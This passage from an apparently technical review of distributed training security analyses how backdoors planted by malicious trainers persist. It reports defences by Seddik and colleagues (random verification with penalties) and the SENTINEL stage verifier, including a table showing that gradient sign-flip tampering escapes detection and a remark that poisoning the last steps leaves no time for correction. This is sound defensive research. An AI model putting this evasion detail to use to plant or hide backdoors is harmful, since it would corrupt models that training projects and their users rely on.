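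Once the backdoor works, it disappears only after $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row, and any malicious step restarts the count. The expected time this takes is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

If $\pi$ is 10 in the same example, the backdoor lasts 53 steps on average. The model assumes that a faded backdoor is then only one malicious step from working again. In the attacker's best case, that step comes after five steps on average, so the backdoor is active 91% of the time over a long run. In the worst case, where an honest step sends the attacker back to the start, the average wait is 3,125 steps and the backdoor is active 1.7% of the time. These bounds are too far apart to show whether honest training alone will protect a project.

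Seddik and colleagues have the owner verify a random 10% of steps. The owner rejects any malicious update it catches and reduces that trainer's weight in future selections by a fifth. They simulated this with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trainer, no defence | 99.80% | 79.65% | 185 seconds |
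| Honest steps only | 99.52% | 80.09% | 185 seconds |
| Honest steps and 10% checks | 7.20% | 80.06% | 193 seconds |

Honest steps alone did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. In this experiment, two malicious steps were enough to implant it, and it survived 27 honest ones. By the paper's formulas, such a backdoor would be active at least 64% of the time even if only one selection in ten were malicious, so the defense has to rely mostly on the checks and penalties.

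The checks also take time to work. In a shorter experiment with the same checks, the attack was still close to its maximum after 1,000 steps when half the trainers were malicious. The fall to 7.20% after 10,000 steps is harder to explain. At first, the checks would catch a malicious trainer about once every 22 steps, and each catch would reduce the weight of only one of the 50 by a fifth. By a rough calculation from these settings, more than 20% of selections would still be malicious at the end, which by the same formulas is enough to keep the backdoor active nearly all the time. The penalties in the simulation may have been harsher than the text describes, or the backdoor may have faded faster than the formulas assume.

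The result also depends on a reliable verifier. Seddik and colleagues simulated one that catches 90% of the malicious steps it checks, modelled on *PoTS*. *PoTS* mainly reports distances between weights rather than detection rates. Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who did could poison the last few steps and leave honest trainers no time to undo them.

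Trainers in this model take turns, whereas federated learning averages updates within each round. Averaging dilutes a malicious update, so five malicious steps in the chain don't correspond to five federated rounds.

Every trainer, including the attacker, also has access to the training batches. The chain depends only on the number of steps, so the formulas would apply to an attacker without data, but nobody has measured $\tau$ or $\pi$ for one. Such an attacker might need more steps, and its backdoor might fade faster or slower than usual. Where the owner assigns the batches, an attacker that couldn't read them would be easy to catch, because it couldn't compute the expected update. But in ordinary federated learning the owner doesn't have the clients' batches, so it can't repeat their steps without something like the private audits in *OPFL*.

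### Checking the stages of a pipeline

For pipelines, Lu and colleagues proposed having a second machine repeat each worker's computation. That catches any difference, but halves the speed of training. SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, avoids the duplicate work. (The recorder built by Zhang and colleagues is also called Sentinel, but the two are unrelated.)

SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the values that workers at a stage have sent, and compares every new message with it on four measures, including the average difference and the share of values whose sign has changed. SENTINEL bans a worker whose messages repeatedly differ too much from the average. The method requires that all workers are honest during a warm-up period, that all machines in the first and last stages are honest, and that a majority in every other stage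 is honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages, and made a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage malicious. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and 100% is a perfect score.

| What malicious workers sent | Tampering with activations | Tampering with gradients |
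|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | 100% | 94–100% |
| Random values | 100% | 100% |
| Correct values with every sign reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Correct values with 1–30% of signs flipped | 94–100% | 0% |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 100% |
| Correct values plus noise | 88% | 100% |
| Noise shaped to look normal | 100% | 86–88% |

SENTINEL missed every attack that changed the signs of gradients. These attacks did limited damage, raising the model's final error from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, while some of the attacks SENTINEL caught would have pushed the error above 10. When 37.5% of workers were malicious and used several attacks at once, SENTINEL's F1 score was 87% to 90%. The score fell to 80% for a four-billion-parameter model, where SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers.

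None of these attacks was a backdoor, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats their method doesn't address. They prove that tampering small enough to escape detection can only slightly affect where training converges. This limits sabotage but may not rule out a backdoor, since Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline backdoor hardly changed the training loss.

The honest majority is also harder to guarantee than it may seem. If a project assigns workers at random to $s$ stages with $d$ workers each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the number of malicious workers is at most

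$$\frac{ds}{2} - s\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}}$$

With 16 stages of 100 workers and a 95% guarantee, the theorem allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600. With eight workers per stage, as in the main experiment, the allowed number is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of that size.

### Volunteers, institutions and phones

The practical checks depend on who takes part and whether their data is private. An open volunteer project that trains on public text can repeat a random sample of steps without exposing anyone's data. It can't rely much on trusted hardware, because volunteers have physical access to their own machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues say projects commonly start training in a controlled environment and admit the public once training is stable. They also advise keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage.

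A group of hospitals or banks can vouch for its members, so fake clients are a smaller threat than a real member whose systems an attacker has taken over. Private audits like those in *OPFL* suit such a group because it is small and its data is sensitive, and trusted hardware is safer in a guarded server room than in a volunteer's home. Members who don't fully trust the server can ask it to prove that it combined their updates correctly. None of these checks would reveal false labels on a member's scans, so the group would still have to test the model's behaviour.

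Trusted hardware looks more practical than the alternatives for a fleet of phones. Many phone processors already have a protected area, and recording adds far less work than a cryptographic proof. A private audit would require the phone to stay connected and share disguised pieces of its data, and few people would pay a deposit to use a keyboard. But Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on Raspberry Pis, with at most 256 training examples at a time. Their threat model also excludes physical tampering, even though someone who buys thousands of phones to attack a project could tamper with them.
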